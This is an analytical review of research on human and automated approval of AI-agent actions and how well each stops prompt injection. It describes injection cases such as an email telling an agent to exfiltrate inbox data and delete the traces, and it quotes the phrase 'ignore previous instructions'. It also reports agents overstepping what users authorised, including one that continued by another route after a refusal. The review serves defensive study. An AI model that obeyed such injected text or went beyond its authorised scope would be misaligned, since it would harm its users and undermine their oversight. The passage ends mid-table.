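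The table shows how many prompts a reviewer who catches 80 per cent of attacks would refuse for each attack stopped.

| Attacks per million prompts | Refusals per attack stopped, if 3% of harmless prompts are refused | Refusals per attack stopped, if 0.1% are refused |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 38 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 376 | 13 |
| 10 | 3,751 | 126 |

When attacks are this rare, the chance that a refusal is correct depends more on how often users refuse harmless prompts than on how well they spot attacks. A course that raised the catch rate from 80 to 90 per cent would stop ten more attacks in the example. If it also led users to refuse 4 per cent of harmless prompts instead of 3, it would block about 10,000 more legitimate actions. Users would soon notice that their refusals were almost always mistakes, and many would go back to approving everything.

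The same arithmetic applies to software detectors. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, tested three general-purpose injection detectors on 10,000 real résumés, 100 of which contained text hidden from human readers to influence the screening. DataSentinel caught 87 of the 100 but also flagged more than 9,000 harmless résumés. Only 0.9 per cent of its alarms were right, slightly below the 1 per cent it would have achieved by flagging every résumé. PromptArmor was right in 58 per cent of its alarms but caught only seven of the 100. The test put these detectors at a disadvantage because they look for hidden commands, and most of the applicants who hid text had hidden keywords instead. Zhang and colleagues got much better results with a detector that also checks whether a person could see the text.

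Staged attacks would make refusals look more useful without changing the number of real attacks. Suppose a company adds 10,000 staged attacks to the million prompts, and the reviewer performs as before. About one refusal in five would stop an attack, staged or real, which might persuade people that checking is worthwhile, but only one in 476 would stop a real attack. A company that reported only the first figure would greatly overstate how often a refusal stops a real attack.

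### How often agents meet injected instructions

The figure of 100 attacks per million prompts is an assumption. To know the base rate, a company would have to count how often its agents read injected instructions, follow them, and trigger a permission prompt as a result. The research published in 2026 mostly measures how many injections exist in particular places, which doesn't show how many lead to permission prompts.

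The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), which searched about 1.2 billion public web addresses from an October 2025 archive for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches. It confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. An agent that read 10,000 of the searched pages at random would have about an 8 per cent chance of meeting at least one injection.

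Few of those injections threatened an agent's user. Many told AI systems to produce nonsense, apparently to disrupt automated data collection, and others tried to protect content or detect bots. In a larger set of 15,387 injections that included two other sources, only 13 tried to extract secrets or hidden instructions. Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The closed-source models followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials. An agent with tools may behave differently from a model that is only summarising.

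One page in 124,000 is also a lower bound. The search could miss injections in other languages or with unfamiliar wording, and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents. But agents don't visit pages at random, and injections were less common on the most popular sites.

Google searched the same public archive and reported in April 2026 that most matches were harmless, often because the page was explaining prompt injection. It found only a few attempts at data theft, mostly crude. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute rate, so the risk per user can't be calculated from the increase. Google expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated.

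Rates are much higher where people have something to gain. Zhang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés collected by the recruitment company hireEZ and found hidden text meant to influence screening in about 1 per cent. More than nine in ten of these résumés hid only content such as extra skills, not instructions. Going by their percentages, about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400, gave the AI an explicit instruction. That is nearly 90 times the rate for web pages, though a recruiter's agent that obeyed would wrongly recommend a candidate rather than leak the recruiter's files.

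Email is probably the most important source of prompt injection for agents that manage an inbox, but it is poorly measured. Microsoft (2026) searched messages for invisible characters that can hide instructions from people while leaving them readable to AI models. An early version of the search also matched the English, Scottish and Welsh flag emojis. In February the number of matches jumped from about 21,000 in one day to more than 1.3 million the next, and later passed 2 million a day. The researchers examined a sample and found no instructions to an AI. The sampled messages were ordinary phishing, and spammers had used the characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them. The number of matches was therefore not a reliable measure of prompt injection.

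Real attacks do occur. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported injections on live websites, including one meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. In February 2026, Microsoft described many attempts to use "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant product recommendations in AI assistants' memory. Neither report gives a rate per task.

The base rate also differs greatly between users. Someone whose agent only edits their own documents may never encounter an injection, while a recruiter whose agent opens files from strangers may encounter several a year. A determined attacker can also target one person, and an average across all users is then almost useless for estimating that person's risk. For permission prompts in general, the figure of one attack in 10,000 could be wrong by a factor of ten or more in either direction. If attacks were ten times as common, the reviewer in the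 example would still refuse 38 prompts for each attack stopped.

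## Experiments with people supervising manipulated agents

In a few recent experiments, people worked with an AI agent that did something harmful in front of them. The results apply more directly to agent users than any phishing research does. Most participants missed the harmful action even though it occurred within a single session, whereas a real user might go months without encountering one.

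### Nine jobs with a hijacked assistant

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people tasks to do with an agent's help on HAT-Lab, a platform they built for the study. The tasks used realistic materials, such as a working webmail account or a set of CVs. The researchers planted a manipulation in the materials, the agent's memory or one of its tools. In their trial runs, the manipulation redirected the agent 98.9 per cent of the time.

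Each person did three of the nine jobs, because all nine would have taken more than two hours. In the email job, one message contained instructions for the agent to collect personal details from the rest of the inbox, send them to the attacker, and then delete both the message and the reply. In the hiring job, a CV contained invisible text that inflated the candidate's qualifications. In the travel job, the description of a ride-booking tool included an instruction to add ten dollars to a competitor's fare.

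The manipulations varied a lot in seriousness. In the cover-letter task, hidden text made the agent spell "University" as "Universität". In another task, the agent carried over the user's heart surgery from an earlier task and mentioned it in a flight booking, a privacy failure that can happen without an attacker.

Participants didn't know the study was about security. Li and colleagues asked them whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable in the agent's output, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Anyone who had noticed something then described it, and those who described the attack correctly were counted as having identified the attack.

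Each participant saw one of three kinds of warning. Those who saw a single notice about possible risks at the start noticed something odd 8.6 per cent of the time and identified the attack 2.7 per cent of the time. Those who saw a small reminder beside every response from the agent noticed something odd 20 per cent of the time. The rest got an alert when the agent produced suspicious output and had to acknowledge it before continuing their work. They noticed something odd 25 per cent of the time and identified the attack 17.2 per cent of the time.

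Li and colleagues describe the 8.6 per cent as a share of participants, but it is almost certainly a share of jobs, because they also report that 85 of the 303 participants (28 per cent) noticed something at least once.

The group sizes are a bigger problem. The methods section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99, but the results give 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of noticing, 14.1 per cent, fits the second set of numbers, since groups of nearly equal size would have produced about 17.8 per cent. Random assignment to three equal groups would almost never produce such an uneven split. If the researchers recruited some participants later, or moved them between groups, the people who saw alerts may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results. The gap between 8.6 and 25 per cent is too large to be chance, but the alerts may not have caused all of it.

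The study also didn't measure whether people stopped the agent after noticing a manipulation. Every job contained a manipulation, so we can't tell how often people would have said "unsure" about an agent that was working properly.

### Expertise and confidence didn't help

Technical experts noticed slightly less often than other participants under all three warnings (6.8 per cent against 9.6 with the notice, 18.4 against 21.5 with the reminder, and 22.2 against 26.5 with the alert). Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and take its honesty for granted. When the three groups are pooled, the rates are about 12 per cent for experts and 15 per cent for everyone else. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that experts did worse.

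Participants' confidence and self-reported checking habits did not predict whether they noticed a problem. Those who were confident that they could spot problems with AI noticed 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for those who were less confident. The participants who had said that they often or always double-checked AI output, about three quarters of the total, noticed 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for the rest.

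Li and colleagues found two strong predictors of whether people noticed something wrong. People who rated the agent's output as inconsistent with what they expected noticed something 24 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for those who rated it as consistent. People who distrusted the output showed a similar pattern. Neither predictor is much use, because participants gave these ratings after seeing the output, and someone who has just spotted a mistake will naturally rate the output as less consistent and less trustworthy.

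The researchers also argue that people know which jobs are risky but don't act on that knowledge. Participants gave the attack on a medical report the highest severity rating, 4.33 out of 5, yet noticed it only 7.3 per cent of the time. But the sample questionnaire reveals the manipulation before asking for the severity rating, so a high rating doesn't show that people understood the danger while they were working.

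### Why alerts helped with some jobs and not others

In the cover-letter job, people noticed something 6.3 per cent of the time with the notice and 40 per cent of the time with the alert. The rate rose from 9.8 to 50 per cent in a web-search job, but only from 7.9 to 15 per cent in the travel job and from 9.3 to 15 per cent in the email job.

Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it was to check the agent's work. An alert prompts users to look again, and in the cover letter they can see the odd German spelling. In the search task, the agent had invented its citations, and a user can look one up in seconds. The travel comparison looks fine even when reread. To find the extra ten dollars, users would have to look up the competitor's fare elsewhere, which is the work they had given to the agent. In the email task, the agent had deleted both the malicious message and its own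 reply, so there was little left to check.

This explanation makes sense, but the sample was small. The alert group had 60 people split across three sets of jobs, so about 20 did each one, and 40 per cent is about eight people and 15 per cent about three. The jobs also differed in many ways besides how hard checking was. A better test would use the same attack in two conditions and make the evidence easy to find in only one.

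The alerts, like the warning banners in the first ETH Zurich trial, had an advantage because the researchers knew where every attack was. The paper doesn't explain what triggered the alerts or whether harmless output ever did. Even with that advantage, people who saw the alerts noticed nothing in three quarters of the jobs. The banners cut clicks by about two thirds, but an employee who sees one only has to avoid clicking a link, while HAT-Lab's participants had to work out what was wrong.

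The warnings had the opposite of the intended effect on some people. Participants who missed the attack often reported trusting AI systems more afterwards, especially if they had seen reminders or alerts. One wrote that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Some employees at the ETH Zurich partner company likewise took the phishing lesson as a sign that someone was protecting them.

### Would a simulated attack teach people anything?

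Li and colleagues propose using HAT-Lab for training, as a "security flight simulator" in which people can safely experience an attack and learn from it. In the small experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people checked an automated aid more thoroughly after seeing it fail, which gives some reason to expect that such training would help.

HAT-Lab's evidence that experiencing attacks makes people more cautious is thin. In the groups with reminders and alerts, more than 90 per cent of the people who had noticed an attack said they would be more careful in future. The researchers never tested them again, and had no comparison group that used the platform without any attacks. The figure also excludes most participants. The paper's introduction attributes the increased caution to "deceived users", but the result comes from people who noticed something was wrong. Those who noticed nothing most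 need training, and many of them left with more trust in AI than when they arrived.

The study also gives a good reason to doubt such promises. People who said at the start that they often checked AI output were no better at noticing attacks than people who said they didn't. People who promise at the end to check more carefully may mean it and still not notice more attacks.

HAT-Lab may already have the data for a rough test of training. The questionnaire for the cover-letter job ends by revealing that one of the letters had been manipulated. The other questionnaires probably revealed attacks too, since participants rated the severity of all nine. If people filled in the questionnaires between jobs, they knew about one attack before they started the next job. If training helps, they should then have done better on their third job than on their first. The paper gives conflicting accounts of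 when people answered these questions and doesn't compare earlier jobs with later ones.

One result does suggest that people learn from experience. Among participants given only the notice, those who had (or thought they might have) heard of or experienced problems with AI systems noticed something in 9.5 per cent of attacks, compared with 5.0 per cent for those who hadn't. These experiences weren't randomly assigned, so the difference may have other causes.

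### One dangerous command

The largest experiment is Anthropic's test of its own programming agent, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it was measuring.

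They refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated action check, an AI classifier that allows or blocks actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused only 6 commands that the check allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these by subtraction.

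| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The figure at the bottom of the first column measures how well people catch dangerous commands. A company that already has an automated check needs to know how often people would catch the dangerous commands that the check misses. The check let 116 commands through, and testers caught 6 of them, or about 5 per cent. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, barely more than the check stopped alone.

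If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They probably caught fewer because some commands look harmless to both people and software. This weakens the argument that the user is a useful extra layer of defence.

People might do better than these figures suggest if they were backing up an automated check. The testers had to answer every prompt, while someone working behind an automated check would see only a few and might read them more carefully. Anthropic didn't test that arrangement, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

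Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with research on habituation. Some of the drop may have occurred because people who approve everything quickly get through more prompts in the same time, and so are more likely to reach the fiftieth. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

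Most of the study's other limits may make the testers look worse than real users. The code wasn't theirs and the environment existed only for the study, so nothing they cared about could break. A developer who sees a command that would delete their own work has more reason to stop. On the other hand, the testers were paid professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and many people who use agents for office work couldn't read a shell command.

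Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome, because it published the study to explain why it was replacing permission prompts with the automated check. Anthropic gives no figures for how often the testers or the check stopped harmless commands. If the testers refused 3 per cent of the harmless prompts, their d′ score would be about 0.8. The German office staff scored 1.1 on phishing emails before any training, though they knew they were looking for fakes.

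A dangerous command isn't necessarily the result of prompt injection. Agents sometimes propose destructive actions by mistake, whereas an attacker who wanted approval would try to make the request look ordinary, so the testers might have caught even fewer real attacks. Anthropic commissioned a separate test with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models with the automated check switched on. No people took part, so the results can't be compared with the testers'. The check also can't have made much difference, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against the company's latest models without it.

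None of the 1,053 testers was trained in what to look for, so the study measured how well untrained reviewers perform, but not how much training would help.

### Rules written in advance

If people are bad at judging an agent's actions one by one, they might do better by deciding beforehand what it may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment on this. Participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model automatically allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. A third group wrote four rules before the agent started, and these rules determined whether each kind of action ran, was blocked or needed approval.

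*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results of a study with 113 participants. Rules that people wrote themselves blocked fewer of the excessive actions than either of the other methods. Most of the excessive actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

These results suggest that people need help to restrict an agent's access well. For example, a rule that lets an agent send email allows unwanted messages as well as wanted ones. Teaching people which rules to write might be more promising than teaching them to spot attacks. However, the agent in this experiment overstepped without being manipulated by an outsider, and the participants weren't taught which rules to write.

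### People fall for the same tricks themselves

Asking a person to confirm an agent's action helps only if the person would make a better decision than the agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Obvious Invisible Threat*, gave the same manipulated web pages to six agents and 39 people. The people did the tasks themselves rather than supervising an agent. Each played a character with invented personal details, and the researchers told them to avoid privacy violations.

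In fine-print injection, the attack that gives the study its name, a privacy policy popped up before the user could finish. It contained instructions to enter information unrelated to the task, such as a credit score, with a plausible reason for the request. Of the 39 people, 38 accepted the policy and 35 (89.7 per cent) then entered the information. The agents did so between 18 and 74 per cent of the time, so people did worse than every agent.

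These agents date from early 2025, and newer models resist such attacks much better. The human figure is less likely to have changed, because hardly anyone reads privacy policies. But it may exaggerate how careless people are, since the personal details belonged to a fictional person. Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable because a table and the text disagree. A setting that subscribed people to a paid service unless they switched it off worked on 76.9 per cent of them in the table but 35.9 per cent in the text. The figures for a second attack also differ slightly, but those for the fine print match.

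The safest agent in the study was Operator, an early browser agent from OpenAI, which followed the fine print only 18 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to caution, because Operator stopped or asked the user whenever it came across sensitive information. It completed fewer than half of these tasks. Its safety therefore depended partly on the user's answer, and most people in the study would probably have answered wrongly.

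*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) reports a better result for human supervision. Dark patterns are web designs that push people into choices they didn't intend, such as a box already ticked to share their data. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator doing another eight. They approved Operator's actions by letting the recording play and objected by skipping ahead. Averaged over the 16 tasks, they avoided the dark pattern 72 per cent of the time alone and 85 per cent when supervising. The paper reports improvements on 14 of the 16 tasks, but its own figures show ten improvements, four ties and two declines.

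Much of the improvement came from the agent. In an earlier phase with no supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. In those five tasks, supervisors avoided the pattern 54 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for people working alone. This advantage may not hold up, because only about 11 people did each task in each condition.

Supervisors often avoided a dark pattern without recognising it, because they ended the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions. They were also slightly less likely than people working alone to report noticing a manipulative design, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent selected. Every task in this study contained a trick, so the results don't show how often people who stop at the first surprise would interrupt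 tasks without one.

### Practice and feedback

The experiment that comes closest to testing training didn't involve attacks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 programmers to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, a mistake that the automatic tests didn't catch. In one, the program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had really performed.

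They fixed 27.8 per cent of the silent defects before seeing these results and 51.4 per cent afterwards. They went beyond the compulsory tests about 92 per cent of the time in both rounds, but their checks seem to have become better targeted, and they were more likely to understand what they found. An agent user who learned to ask where a task could have gone wrong would be learning the same skill.

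It's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the feedback, because everyone received it and there was no comparison group. People may have improved from practice, or because they had reason to expect more defects. One participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". That was a good guess in the experiment, where a third of the tasks had a silent defect, but it would usually be wrong at work.

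The effect of seeing a failure may also fade quickly. Some tasks contained an obvious defect that made the tests fail. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after one of these tasks, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it is right, a staged attack might make users more careful for the next task or two, but the benefit would be lost if the agent then worked properly for weeks.

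People were highly confident in 79 per cent of the cases where they had missed a silent defect, and seeing their results hardly changed their confidence. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In HAT-Lab, experts did no better than other participants, perhaps because the task was different. Programmers learn to find mistakes in code, but most people aren't trained to notice that an outsider has redirected an assistant.

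### Nobody has yet tested a course

No published experiment appears to have trained people to supervise an AI agent and then compared them with untrained people when the agent was attacked. Recommendations to train users rest on other evidence. For example, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend that organisations teach people who oversee agents to recognise signs of their own fatigue, and rotate them to keep them alert. They base this on automation research and haven't tested it with agents.

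A survey gives some indication of how knowledge alone might affect the way people supervise agents. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) questioned 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who answered, 73 per cent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Among the developers who knew of one, 70 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

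Learning about incidents probably doesn't make people careless. Developers who hand over the most work may also follow news about agents most closely, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for this. They may also be more honest about their habits. But if knowing the risks made people much more careful, the developers who knew about incidents should have been the more careful group. Developers who worried more about the risks were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details from a request, but no more likely to use safeguards such as restricting the agent's access.

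Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not significantly less likely to approve actions without close review. Among them, 61 per cent often did so for some type of action, compared with 67 per cent of other developers. Teaching people to check an agent's finished work might therefore do little to improve how they answer permission prompts. However, developers who inspected diffs, which list exactly what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests for sensitive files without close review.

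A proper trial of training would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign some users to a course that included a simulated attack and give the others the same practice without the attack. A few weeks later, they could slip one harmful request into each person's ordinary work and count how many harmful and harmless requests each group refused. If untrained people caught 13.6 per cent of the harmful requests, as Anthropic's testers did, and the course doubled that rate, a trial with about 140 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A company that can pay for 1,053 testers could afford a trial of that size. If the course worked only as well as embedded phishing training did at UC San Diego Health, the rate would rise to about 14.8 per cent, and the trial would need roughly 13,000 people in each group to detect the difference.

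## Usage records and incidents from deployed agents

In those experiments, researchers chose the harmful requests and most participants had nothing of their own to lose. Companies that sell agents also keep records of how people use them for real work. Nearly all the published records come from programmers, who can judge a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) better than most office workers, so these records probably reflect the best-informed users.

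Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that users of Claude Code approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic put the figure at 97 per cent. Neither account gives the period it covers or the method of counting. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have become better at proposing commands they wanted.

Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them for approval. Anthropic suggests that people examine plans more closely than single requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and concludes that a raw one-line command gives users the least information, while plans and previews of file changes give them the most.

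Users can reject a plan because they spotted a danger or because they would prefer another method. The 39 per cent figure suggests that many people read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but it doesn't show that they would notice a harmful step.

### Why a 97 per cent approval rate could be right

Most requests are harmless. If one in 10,000 were an attack, a user who refused every attack and nothing else would approve 99.99 per cent of requests. At that rate, people who approve 97 per cent refuse more often than security requires, and most of their refusals must be for ordinary reasons, such as a command they didn't want.

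*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated action check in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In an illustrative snapshot of use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed within a sandbox, a confined area where the agent can work without approval. The check reviewed the other 720 and approved 99 per cent of them, refusing seven. A reviewer can therefore examine every request and still approve almost all of them. This doesn't show that the check is less careful than Claude Code's users, because the two agents request approval for different kinds of action.

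A reviewer who reads no prompts can have the same approval rate as one who reads them all. Suppose two people each answer 1,000 prompts, and approving one of those prompts would send private files to an attacker. Both refuse 30, so both have an approval rate of 97 per cent. The first person reads every prompt and refuses the attack, while the second refuses at random and has a 3 per cent chance of stopping it.

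To tell these two people apart, a company needs to know what they approved. The best evidence would be how often people refuse requests that are known to be harmful, which is what Anthropic measured with its 1,053 testers, together with how often they refuse harmless ones. Ordinary logs could provide weaker evidence:

- whether users refuse dangerous types of action more often than routine ones
- whether they take longer over long commands than short ones, since nobody can read ten lines in half a second
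- whether they refuse less often as a session goes on
- how often they later undo or complain about something they approved.

Neither of Anthropic's accounts breaks down the approval rate for ordinary use in any of these ways.

Surveys partly fill the gap. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. For requests to use the internet or outside services, 36 per cent often did so. The share was lower for requests to read passwords and other sensitive files, which is evidence that approval is not purely a reflex, but it was still 21 per cent.

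Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. One person they interviewed refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Someone in that position has little reason to think refusing achieves anything.

### Permissions that last

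Many users have reduced the number of permission prompts they see. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written at least one standing permission for shell commands, a rule that lets the agent run a type of command without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62 per cent of users had ever either switched prompts off or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands. Prompts were off at the start of 25 per cent of interactive sessions.

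Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic says that 5 per cent allow any shell command, and another 43 per cent allow anything run through a programming language such as Python. The second permission is nearly as broad as the first, because an agent can put almost any action into a Python script. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether both figures are shares of all users, but if they are, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one this broad.

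Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had allowed the agent to start another copy of itself with the safeguards off. These users presumably knew that agents can go wrong, so a course explaining the danger would have taught them little. It would be more useful to teach people how to write narrow rules that prevent just as many interruptions.

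People also use these rules just to get rid of prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of a different permission system, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" for this purpose, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

Automatic approval has contributed to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that problems with user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the agent acted under automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge, and some reports involved both problems. Training could warn people about automatic approval, but it can't help much with uninformative prompts, since a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. Because the study started from reports of damage, it can't show how often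 automatic approval leads to harm.

People without a software background may prefer an agent to ask before it acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This gave them little protection, because they then approved most of the excessive actions that went ahead.

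### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions.

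Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the experienced users were an unusual group. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Some of the difference may come from the kind of person who uses an agent that much.

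The interruptions also had little to do with security. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 of them by cause, and the most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Suspected attacks don't appear among the common reasons. Similarly, 65 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34 per cent did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Developers may have neither reason to stop a manipulated agent that finishes their task normally.

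Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with extra precautions. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards.

Independent logs confirm that users actively oversee their agents. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects coding sessions from developers who chose to make them public. In its Claude Code data, users interrupted between 3.5 and 5.2 per cent of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent was writing, and followed about 46 per cent of prompts with a correction or objection. Claude stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. Anthropic had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted, and had presented these questions as an important form of oversight. In the public sessions, users interrupted more often than Claude asked,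 so they did most of the correcting.

### From user approval to automated checks

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting software approve individual agent actions. Anthropic described its automated action check, auto mode, in March, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval.

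On 14 August, Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced that the check would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started with the check, but those run by scripts or set up for US health-privacy rules still started with manual approval.

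According to Anthropic's March account, software first scans what the agent reads and adds a warning if the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. Before the agent acts, a separate AI model compares the action with what the user asked for. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read, so instructions planted in that material can't reach the model directly. A quick first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. Routine actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip the check. Narrow standing permissions still apply, but those broad enough to let the agent run anything do not.

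When the check blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. These rare prompts resemble the browser malware warnings that most people heed, but nobody has yet published data on how carefully people answer Claude Code's prompts.

### How well the checks perform

Anthropic's March test applied a check to 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and the check blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. The test also included 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. The check missed about nine of these (17 per cent). With so few cases, the true miss rate could be roughly 9 to 30 per cent.

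The 52 cases were all actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed and can't show whether people or software catch more. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action.

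The August account compares real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

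This is encouraging, but users weren't randomly assigned to either method, and those who chose the check may have given the agent different work. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged, which Anthropic doesn't report. Suppose they flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 sessions with the check. Serious harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven with the check, so the check's advantage would disappear. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, the advantage would remain.

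The evidence on prompt injection comes from the test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, in which none of the 720 attempts succeeded with the check on. The attackers had tuned their attacks against an older Claude model and could not adapt them to the newer models or to the check. Adapting can make a large difference. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that, on a separate benchmark, attacks on that older model succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

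Trajectory Labs' results for OpenAI's model are better evidence that a check can stop injections, because that model was vulnerable enough for a check to make a difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent of the time with OpenAI's check. Both companies have since changed their checks. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a safety company, attack its check with made-up cases, and the check's miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after improvements.

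An independent test found that permission checks performed much worse when users gave vague instructions. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked the agent to remove old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved it. The checks approved 54 per cent of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80 per cent in Qwen Code and 93 per cent in Codex.

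The checks often lacked the information they needed to judge an action correctly. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete, and reran the checks on the same actions.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | Out-of-scope actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
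|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
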